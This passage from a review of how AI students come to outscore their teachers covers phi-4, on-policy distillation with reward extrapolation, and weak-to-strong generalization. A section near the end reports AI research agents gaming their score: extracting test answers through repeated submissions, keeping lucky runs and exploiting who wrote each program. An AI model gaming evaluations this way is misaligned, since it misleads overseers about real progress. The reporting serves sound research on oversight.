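| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 82.8 | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 79.5 | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| PhiBench (the developers' own questions) | 48.2 | 56.2 | 72.4 |
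| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 3.7 | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on only two of the 13 benchmarks, GPQA and MATH, and trailed on the rest, usually by more than 5 points. The SimpleQA score makes phi-4 look somewhat worse than it is, because its developers trained it to decline questions it could not answer and the benchmark gives no credit for that. Phi-4's lead on GPQA is uncertain because this version of the benchmark has 198 questions. If each question counts once, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, nearly as large as the lead.

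### What went into phi-4's training

Phi-4 learned from roughly 10 trillion tokens of text before fine-tuning. Synthetic text made up 40% of them and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest came from ordinary web pages, code, books and academic papers. Much of the synthetic text contained information that a language model had not simply produced from memory:

- **Rewritten sources.** A model turned passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning. The facts came from the source. In one variant, a model received existing code and wrote the request that the code would fulfil, so the answer in the training example was the original code.
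- **Majority votes.** The developers collected tens of millions of problems, many without reliable solutions. They generated several answers to a question and used the most common one in place of an answer key. They dropped questions on which all the answers agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent.
- **Tests.** They ran synthetic programs to check that they worked.

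The developers then used two rounds of DPO, a preference training method that makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. For the first round, they looked for single tokens that decide whether a solution succeeds. They stopped a solution at different points, sampled many completions from each point, and checked the final answers against a key or a test suite. This let them find tokens after which the chance of success rose or fell sharply. Each pair in this round contained one token that helped and one that hurt. The second round used about 850,000 pairs of complete answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better.

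After fine-tuning, and before either round of preference training, phi-4 was already 2.5 points ahead of GPT-4o on MATH but 3.3 points behind on the science benchmark GPQA. The first round of preference training raised its GPQA score to 53.6, and the second raised it to 56.1. Its lead on GPQA therefore depended on preference training, and the first round used correct answers that did not come from GPT-4o.

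### How filtering improves on the teacher

Discarding a teacher's wrong answers can produce a student that is more reliable than the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a certain type of problem in one of two ways. Half the time it sets up an equation, which gives the right answer in 90% of cases. Otherwise it guesses from a pattern, which is right in 30% of cases. Its overall accuracy is 60%.

Of 100 sampled solutions, 45 that use equations and 15 that use guesses are correct. If a developer keeps only these 60, equations make up 75% of the training data. A student that copies this mixture, and carries out each method no better than the teacher, gets 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75% of new problems right. It needs no answer key for the new problems because it has learned to use equations more often than the teacher does.

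A majority vote can replace the answer key only when the teacher's most common answer is right. Voting removes scattered errors but keeps consistent ones, as did the low temperature that improved the chess models. Unlike an answer key, it adds no knowledge of the task that the teacher lacks. A fair comparison for a student trained on votes would be the teacher's own majority vote over several attempts. Phi-4's pipeline used votes, keys and tests, so its scores do not show how much each contributed.

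### A check on new contest problems

Phi-4 could also have scored well because its training data contained the benchmark questions. The developers removed text that shared long word sequences with the benchmarks, but this does not catch reworded questions. They therefore tested phi-4 on the American Mathematics Competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all the training data. The four tests contain 78 different questions in total, and each test has a maximum score of 150.

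The developers ran this test on their last three candidate models, and all three averaged more than 89 points. Phi-4 outscored other models of its size and some much larger ones. This is good evidence that phi-4's mathematical ability does not come from memorizing questions, but the contest has no science questions. On PhiBench, whose questions the developers wrote themselves, GPT-4o scored 16 points higher than phi-4, even though the developers had used the benchmark to guide phi-4's development.

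### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, a student learns from text that the teacher wrote. When it later writes its own answers, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and it has seen few examples of how to continue from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training. The teacher then scores every token:

signal = log p_teacher − log p_student

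If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10 and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61 and training makes it less probable. The average signal over the student's answers is highest, at zero, when the two models' probabilities match. The method therefore still trains the student to be an exact copy of the teacher, which would only equal the teacher's score.

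### A teacher that errs at random

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* analyses what happens when the teacher is only an approximation of the expert that the student should match. At each step, the teacher follows a clean expert with probability 1 − η and makes an error with probability η:

p_teacher = (1 − η) · p_clean + η · p_noise

Copying the teacher's complete answers works badly in this situation. If the teacher makes an error on 1% of steps, only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7% of 500-step answers contain no error. After an error, the rest of the answer continues from a point the clean expert might never have reached. The paper proves that in the worst case, the number of demonstrations a student needs grows exponentially with answer length. If the student writes the answers and asks the teacher only about the next step, the number grows much more slowly, and under some conditions it does not depend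 on length at all.

Suppose a teacher picks the right step 80% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong steps. It completes a 31-step problem without an error about 0.1% of the time. But the right step is always the teacher's most probable one, so a student that denoises every step, by learning to take the most probable one, solves every problem.

The same reasoning shows when the method fails. Suppose the clean expert always makes the same choice in a given situation, and the noise gives no single choice a probability above ρ. The teacher gives the right choice a probability of at least 1 − η and any wrong choice at most ηρ, so the right choice remains the most likely if η(1 + ρ) < 1. If the noise always produces the same wrong step, ρ is 1 and the teacher has to be right more than half the time. If it isn't, a student with no other information cannot tell the error from the expert's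 real preference.

In one experiment, small models had to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after division by 7. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of error at each token, and after its first error it produced only noise. The student learned nothing from this teacher through ordinary fine-tuning or standard on-policy distillation, even after more than a million interactions. It reached perfect accuracy with a variant of on-policy distillation in which it always wrote its own most probable token. With a noise-free teacher, the student learned fastest through ordinary fine-tuning.

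The researchers also tested grade-school mathematics with a teacher that solved none of the problems when sampled at a temperature of 4. A smaller student trained with one version of their method still solved some of them. The same teacher solved 59.9% at a temperature of 1, so the student outscored it only at the extreme setting.

### Extrapolating past the teacher

The noisy-expert theory looks for a better policy hidden inside the teacher's choices. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, instead change the target so that it lies beyond the teacher. They add a third model, the reference, which is usually the student before distillation. Their main teachers are copies of that student after reinforcement learning, so the ratio p_teacher/p_ref shows which outputs this training made more or less probable. The student's target is proportional to

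p_ref · (p_teacher / p_ref)^λ

If λ is 1, the reference cancels out and the target is the teacher. If λ is between 0 and 1, the target lies between the reference and the teacher. If λ is above 1, the target lies past the teacher, in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher, which the researchers call reward extrapolation.

Suppose there are two possible answers. The reference gives the first a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6. With λ = 1.25, the first answer gets 0.2 × 3^1.25 = 0.790 and the second gets 0.8 × 0.5^1.25 = 0.336. Dividing by their sum, 1.126, gives the first answer a probability of about 0.70. With λ = 1.5, its probability would be 0.79.

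Lowering the teacher's temperature would have a different effect, because it always raises the probability of the teacher's most likely answer. If the reference gives an answer a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.8, a lower temperature raises the probability above 0.8, but extrapolation with λ = 1.25 lowers it to 0.77. The reference therefore adds information about how reinforcement learning changed the teacher, which the teacher's answers alone do not contain.

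Reinforcement learning theory explains why this might help. If training maximizes a reward r with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference, the ideal result is proportional to p_ref · exp(r/β). Substituting this for the teacher gives the student a target proportional to p_ref · exp(λr/β), which is what the same training would produce with the penalty divided by λ. In theory, the student is therefore copying a more strongly trained version of the teacher, without anyone having to train that version. This improves the student's answers only if the reward measured what makes an answer good.

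### Two teachers merged into one student

Yang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy on mathematics and another on programming, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer or a program that passed all its tests. They then used both copies as teachers for a single student that started from the original model. The student was distilled on the same problems, without rewards. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions and three programming benchmarks.

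| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student fine-tuned on both teachers' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Student after extrapolation (λ = 1.25) | 47.7 | 62.0 |

Ordinary on-policy distillation roughly tied with the teachers, as the ceiling argument predicts. Extrapolation put the student ahead in both subjects, but by less than 2 points. The mathematics scores come from 120 problems with 32 attempts each. Randomness in the answers alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 1.1 points, and another training run might also produce different scores.

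A second group, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), tried the same approach in *REOPD* with Qwen3-4B and similar teachers. The merged student beat its mathematics teacher by 1.0 point but scored slightly below its programming teacher, with 62.9% against 63.5%. When they varied λ for a student with only the programming teacher, the best score was 63.6%. The advantage in mathematics has therefore appeared twice, but the one in programming is doubtful.

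More training did not raise the mathematics teacher to its student's score. Yang and colleagues gave the teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average from 46.0% to 46.9%. A student with this teacher alone reached 48.0% after 50 steps of extrapolation. But extrapolation also made answers longer, so part of the student's gain may come from using more tokens per problem.

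A larger teacher was much harder to beat. A 30B teacher scored 59.7% in mathematics, while the 4B student scored 42.6% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 45.3% with extrapolation.

### An 8B student ahead of a 30B teacher

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (November 2026), Fang, Zhong and colleagues reported a student that outscored its larger teacher. After training, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.11% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 37.03%, while its teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaged 73.82%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's average to 65.74%, and extrapolation raised it to 67.04%.

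The researchers had noticed that teacher and student disagreed 3.5 times as strongly on tokens of style, such as headings and connecting phrases, as on mathematical tokens. Much of an ordinary update therefore goes into copying the teacher's wording. Their method takes the strength of each update from the student's own history:

strength = log p_student − log p_base

Here the base is the student model after pretraining but before fine-tuning. A positive value means that later training made the token more probable. The method reinforces such a token only if the teacher also assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and suppresses a token only if both comparisons are negative. (The full version first subtracts the average value at each position.) The researchers recalculate the values after every round, so they also reflect changes learned during distillation. The method uses no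 rewards for correct answers.

The student's lead of 2.29 points is a little over two standard errors, counting only the randomness of the answers. Four of the six benchmarks have just 30 problems each, so a different set of problems could change the lead. The student scored higher than the teacher on four benchmarks and lower on two. In the other four pairings of teacher and student, the student's average was below the teacher's.

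The difference in size is also less impressive than it looks, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, while the student uses all 8 billion. The researchers had also switched off the "thinking" mode of the student, Qwen3-8B. Its earlier training had covered both modes, so the method may have brought out a latent capability for reasoning. The same student's score in thinking mode would be a useful comparison.

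### Which methods use outcome rewards

Some methods described as on-policy distillation also reward correct answers while the student trains. *Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these rewards to estimate whether following the teacher more closely at a given token would make the student more successful, and weights each token's signal accordingly. The table lists results for three methods. Their benchmarks differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

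| Method and subject | Outcome rewards during distillation | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation, mathematics | No | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| Extrapolation, programming | No | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| Student's own changes, mathematics | No | 76.1 | 73.8 |
| Reward-based weights, mathematics | Yes | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| Reward-based weights, programming | Yes | 48.4 | 52.7 |

The last two rows describe a 1.7B student with a 4B teacher. The student's lead of 0.9 points over its teacher in mathematics is weak evidence, because Wang and colleagues saved the student every 10 steps and reported the version that scored best on the test benchmarks. The lead also depended on a setting that controls how far the weights can vary. The student scored 35.0% at the best of the five values they tried, but between 27.8% and 33.1% at the other four, below its teacher.

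Extrapolation uses no rewards during distillation but benefits from the rewards used to train its teachers. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) build such a teacher from the student itself. They work with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token. They let a copy of the model use more subnetworks, repair the resulting loss of performance, and strengthen the copy with outcome rewards. They then transfer its abilities back to the original by extrapolation. The final models often outscored the copies that had taught them. They did not do so by imitation alone, because rewards based on correct answers from outside had already improved the teachers.

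### When extrapolation amplifies errors

The main objection to extrapolation is that it strengthens every change from the reference to the teacher, including harmful ones. In the earlier example, the probability of the first answer rises from 0.6 to 0.70 whether that answer is right or wrong.

The effect can be much larger for rare tokens. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.001% and the teacher gives it 1%. The token's target probability is about 5% with λ = 1.25 and about 24% with λ = 1.5, so the student would often write tokens that the teacher almost never writes. Yang and colleagues call this a risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward without doing the task better. The reward is the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and distillation uses no answer key to check whether a token with a high ratio is a bad one. In their experiments,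 λ = 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy. They also suggest that their students wrote more than the teachers because this ratio is biased towards long answers.

The ratio is even less reliable when the teacher was not trained from the reference, because the ratio also reflects unrelated differences between the two models. Fang and colleagues applied extrapolation to a Qwen student with a teacher from another family, Xiaomi's MiMo. The student averaged 44.4%, compared with 50.7% after ordinary on-policy distillation. When the teacher is larger than the student, Yang and colleagues recommend using the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference, if it is available. This improved their results but requires an additional large model.

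Sun and colleagues propose limiting the extrapolation at each token. They replace λ with

λ_token = 1 + γ · q

The number q is close to 1 where student and teacher nearly agree and falls quickly towards 0 as they diverge. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the student gives it 0.55, q is about 0.57. If the student gives it 0.40, q is nearly 0, and the student just learns to match the teacher. The factor γ adapts to each batch of training data and cannot exceed 1, so λ_token never exceeds 2.

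Removing q lowered accuracy in mathematics from 47.7% to 43.4%. γ rose close to its limit during training, so the drop probably shows mainly that a λ near 2 is harmful when applied to every token. Removing the limit on γ lowered the score by only 0.5 points. The full method scored between 0.15 points lower and 0.42 points higher than the best fixed λ for each task, so its main advantage is that developers do not have to search for that value.

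Fang and colleagues' method also limits what the student can amplify by requiring the teacher to agree with the direction of each change. When they removed this check, a 1.7B student ended up writing answers of about six tokens and solved none of the problems. But the student and teacher can both be wrong in the same way, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that q cannot detect these cases. Fang and colleagues' check has the same limitation. Detecting such errors takes outside information, such as an answer key or a test suite.

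## Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

The students in on-policy distillation usually had teachers at least as large as themselves. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones. They reported that the strong models almost always outscored the weak ones.

The researchers wanted to use existing models to study a future problem. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgments of their answers, but people may be unable to judge what a much more capable system produces, such as a million lines of complicated code. In the experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisors and a large one for the future system.

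### Measuring the recovered gap

Each experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
3. They fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the "strong ceiling", an estimate of what the large model can do.

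The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give 0.5, so a high PGR can describe a tiny improvement. The PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the ceiling model. It can also exceed 1, because the ceiling model is another trained model, which the student can outscore.

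Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The table summarizes the results of ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students |
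| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, over 40% across some narrow gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language datasets, but in chess, larger students with the same supervisor recovered less. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some chess students perform worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

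Reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human judgments will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

### Skills the student already has

The main explanation is latent capability. A large model may have learned during pretraining to tell correct science answers from wrong ones, but a base model does not reliably apply this skill when given a question. Fine-tuning has to establish which task the model should perform, and labels that are mostly right can do this even if the supervisor is much worse at the task than the student could be.

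If this is right, the largest models should need little training to do well. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks by putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels, while most smaller models did poorly.

The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the correct labels. The probes were 72% accurate on the original large model, 78% on the same model after fine-tuning on weak labels, and 82% on a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels had therefore made the correct ones easier to predict from the network's internal activity.

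The skill seems to develop during pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 471 versions of two 7B models, Pythia and OLMo, saved at different points in pretraining. The supervisors had about a billion parameters, and the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would find more helpful or less harmful. Students built from the earliest versions did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, and their advantage then levelled off.

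Yao and colleagues also found that a linear probe trained on correct labels predicted how well each version would learn from a weak model's labels, with an R² of about 0.90 in one comparison. This correlation is less informative because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen network, so both measurements depend on how easily a linear classifier can extract the answers from that network.

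### Learning the task before the errors

Latent capability alone does not explain why the student gives its own answers instead of the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues point out that the ceiling argument would apply to a student with unlimited data and a perfect fit, so its PGR would be zero.

Real training is limited, and the student can learn the general task before it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples. Since no example had been repeated, the student must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorizing individual labels.

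Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling, and by about 15 points on the language datasets compared with the end of training. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer would not have in the situation the experiment represents.

The students must also have copied some of their supervisors' errors, because in the experiments agreement between the two was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that copied none of its errors could agree with it on at most those 70. A student that copies some errors can agree more often and still score higher than the supervisor. If it gives the same answer on 65 of the 70 questions and on 15 of the 30 that the supervisor gets wrong, the two agree on 80. The student also gets 80 right,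 the 65 plus the other 15 that the supervisor gets wrong.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. This is surprising because a larger network has more capacity to fit the supervisor's labels. The researchers saw the same trend without stopping training early. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when training data are limited.

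### Which errors a student inherits

Students of equally accurate supervisors can improve on them by very different amounts. Burns and colleagues showed this with linear classifiers trained on the internal activity of one language model. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce it perfectly and barely improved on it. In another, the labels were equally accurate but the researchers placed the errors at random, and the student scored far higher than its labels by denoising them.

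A real supervisor, however, usually makes systematic errors, which a student can learn if it has the right features and enough data.

*Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai (2026), makes this precise for linear students. If a student can represent only some patterns, it filters out the part of the supervisor's error that lies outside them and inherits the rest:

student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error

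In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error consists of one part of size 4 and another of size 1. If the student filters out the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, and if it filters out the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

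Li and Cai proved that even unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to determine whether a student will beat its supervisor. The supervisor's answers look the same whether a pattern in them is true or mistaken. Telling which it is requires other information, such as some correct labels or knowledge of how the supervisor was trained.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the copying of errors with an auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces each training label with a mixture:

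target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's own answer

The method rounds the student's own answer to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement an 80% probability of being true, and the student considers it false. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.20, so training favors the student's answer over the supervisor's. The researchers start α at zero and raise it over the first fifth of training so that the student first learns the task from the weak labels.

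With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, as intended. In a few of the most successful cases, they agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels they had trained on.

This is strong evidence for latent capability, because most of each target came from the student itself. The method also used one piece of outside information, that each dataset was split evenly between two labels, and the researchers rounded the student's answers to match that split. The rounding usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases.

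Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss, presumably because they had less reliable answers to reinforce. Other methods improved the chess and reward-modelling results. In chess, it helped to train a series of increasingly large models, each on the labels of the one before. In reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without showing which ones people preferred, added roughly 10 to 20 points to the PGR.

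### Why the experiments may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why supervising a superhuman model may be harder than their results suggest.

**Future models may imitate human errors easily.** The students had not learned to predict the mistakes of small language models, but a model pretrained on human writing learns a lot about what people think and say. To test the most extreme case, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question, so the student could imitate the supervisor by repeating that answer. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

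The students' pretraining data probably included many correct answers to similar questions, written by people. A superhuman model's pretraining data could not include superhuman answers in the same way, so its best abilities might be harder to bring out.

An experiment with images partly addresses the concern about pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear classifiers built on DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. The best student reached 64.2%, while the same model trained on correct labels reached 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 42%. A weak supervisor can therefore bring out a skill that was not demonstrated in the student's pretraining data, at least in image recognition.

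### How much the weak labels contribute

PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the student's own performance before training. This matters when the student already outperforms the supervisor. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the student's starting performance for several pairs of models. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisors have 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters and come from the same families as the students.

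| | Qwen3-14B | OLMo2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 52.6% | 43.1% |
| Student before training | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| Student trained on trust-filtered weak labels | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Same model trained on correct labels | 87.0% | 81.2% |

After training on randomly chosen weak labels, OLMo has a PGR of 0.83. But it would have scored 0.81 without that training, which improved its accuracy by less than one point. Qwen's PGR rises from 0.78 before training to 0.97 after. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, training on the randomly chosen labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement for Qwen and only 12% for OLMo.

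*Trust-filtered* labels are those that a second, small network rates as likely to be correct. It estimates this likelihood from the supervisor's internal activity as the supervisor finishes an answer. The researchers trained the network on questions with known answers from one benchmark, then used it to choose labels from other benchmarks. About 98% of the multiple-choice labels it selected were correct.

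The filtered labels worked about as well as correct ones for most of the students trained on multiple-choice questions. But the filter had learned from an answer key, so the students benefited from information beyond the supervisor's answers. The filter worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

On chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B scored higher when trained on the supervisor's filtered labels (44.1%) than on correct labels for randomly chosen puzzles (39.9%). Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, Qwen3-14B still scored 43.6%.

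### What the supervisor knows and the student does not

A weak supervisor can also teach its student something new. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks, using the confidence loss. Unlike in the previous experiment, the supervisors started out ahead of their students, because they had already been fine-tuned on the task. The students averaged 75.1% before training and 82.5% after it, while their supervisors averaged 79.2%. Models trained on correct labels reached 86.3%, so the overall PGR was about 0.46.

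The researchers then separated the test questions according to who could answer them:

- On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the model trained on correct labels got right, the student was correct 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to latent capability.
- On questions that the supervisor got right but the model trained on correct labels got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time. They attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

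The 42.2% figure is probably too high an estimate of how much knowledge the supervisor passed on. The questions had only two possible answers, and a second model trained on the same correct labels would also have got some of them right, because some of any model's errors are due to chance in training.

Other evidence suggests that the supervisor's knowledge matters. Students improved more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured the similarity of two models' errors after subtracting the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, and found a correlation of −0.85 between this similarity and the student's improvement. The correlation shrank to −0.35 when they also controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Much of the original relationship therefore reflected how much more accurate the supervisor had been than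 the student.

### Whether the student has to be the stronger model

Theorists have proposed several conditions under which a student can outperform a weak supervisor. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses the case in which pretraining has already narrowed down where the relevant feature lies, from the inputs' d dimensions to a much smaller set of s dimensions. The student then only has to find the right direction within that smaller set. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, this takes about s^1.5 weakly labelled examples, or about 1,000 when s = 100, however large d is.

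They also proved that the student keeps the features it had learned for other tasks, while standard fine-tuning can destroy features that resemble the new one. But the labels are not the only difference between the two procedures, because in the weak-to-strong version the student also chooses inputs that are almost all relevant to the task, and the algorithm transforms the supervisor's scores before training. The proof assumes that pretraining has already sorted the student's neurons by task, so it explains how weak labels can bring out a feature but not how the student acquired the knowledge that makes this possible.

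In other theories, the student has more capacity than its teacher, is more strongly regularized, or stops training early. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) proved that none of these conditions is strictly necessary. Their teacher and student are linear models with p coefficients each. The teacher learns from noisy data, and the student learns from the teacher's predictions on m new inputs until it fits them exactly.

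If m is at least p, the predictions determine all the coefficients, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. If m is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the predictions. The training procedure picks the smallest, so the student loses part of what the teacher learned. The student beats the teacher if the lost part contains more noise than signal, and does worse if the reverse is true. The shortage of labels acts as regularization, much as repeated fitting does in self-distillation.

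Depending on the data, the student may outperform the teacher for every m below p, within one range, or within two separate ranges. Zeinalpour and Najafi point to a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. The proof shows that a student can outperform its teacher without latent capability, but not that this mechanism produced much of the gain in OpenAI's experiments. The students in those experiments were far more capable than their supervisors, and the checkpoints Yao and colleagues tested show how much pretraining matters for language models.

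### Automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to have AI agents find better weak-to-strong methods. The full report, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters as the supervisor and a newer Qwen base model with 4 billion as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

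Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results through a forum. Their best method had a PGR of 0.97, and the project cost about $18,000.

Many of the agents' methods relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched inside the student for a pattern that consistently separated better answers from worse ones, and gave more weight to training examples where this pattern agreed with the supervisor. It then adjusted the student to choose confidently and to pick the same answer regardless of the order in which the answers appeared. Because this involves much more than imitation, the PGR measures how much latent capability the agents could bring out, rather than how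 well a student can do by copying its supervisor.

The comparison with the human researchers also favoured the agents, which could submit predictions for the test questions any number of times and see the resulting PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, so the best score is probably inflated.

### How the agents gamed the score

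Some agents raised their scores without solving the intended problem:

- **Common answers.** In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct. It ignored the supervisor and had the student choose that answer.
- **Running the code.** When the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program.
- **Identifying the author.** Agents grouped programs by the language model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct programs.
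- **Lucky runs.** An agent trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation.
- **Extracting the answers.** Agents changed their prediction for a single test question and resubmitted. If the PGR rose, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and agents found new ones after the researchers changed the environment to prevent them. The limit on submissions had to be very low, about ten over hundreds of hours of work, to stop the tricks that depended on test scores. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

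### Transfer to other tasks and models

The agents had seen many test scores, so results on new tasks are better evidence that their methods work. The researchers applied two of the best methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human baseline for programming. The other had a PGR of 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in programming. It depended on the student's untrained judgments, which were much less accurate for code.

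The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's training system. The score improved by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it is one that had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. The method combines the supervisor's labels with the base model's preferences between answers, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, because they prompted it only for a single-token choice between A and B, without any reasoning first.

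## How to tell the explanations apart

The eight cases differ most in what determined the score. The table gives one prominent result from each. A gap is "real" to the extent that it reflects a difference in quality rather than evaluator error or chance.

| Demonstrator | Imitator | Evaluator | Reported gap | How much is real | Best-supported explanation | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
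| 29 clinicians | A linear formula for each | Patients' diagnoses | Correlation of 0.31 against 0.28 | Doubtful; it reversed in the cleanest data | Denoising | How much a simple formula helps whatever its weights |
| ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 | LLaMA models | People | From a tie to 8 points on hard requests | None shown | Copied style, chance | Whether working code earned some of the votes |
| GPT-4 | Xwin-LM 70B | GPT-4 | Won 60.6% of comparisons | Unknown | Training on the judge's preferences, longer answers | How the two compare on an answer key |
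| Players rated below 1000 | ChessFormer | Games against Stockfish | About 450 rating points | Most | Denoising | Why the model capped at 1500 gained nothing |
| Image classifier | The same design, retrained | Answer key | 0.6 to 1.3 points | Nearly all | Regularization, features the teacher missed | The share of each |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | The same model | Test suites | 12.9 points | Most | Latent capability | The effect of answer length; why near-gibberish helped |
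| GPT-4o | Phi-4 | Answer key | 5.8 points in mathematics | Most | Information beyond the demonstrations | The shares of answer keys, votes and tests |
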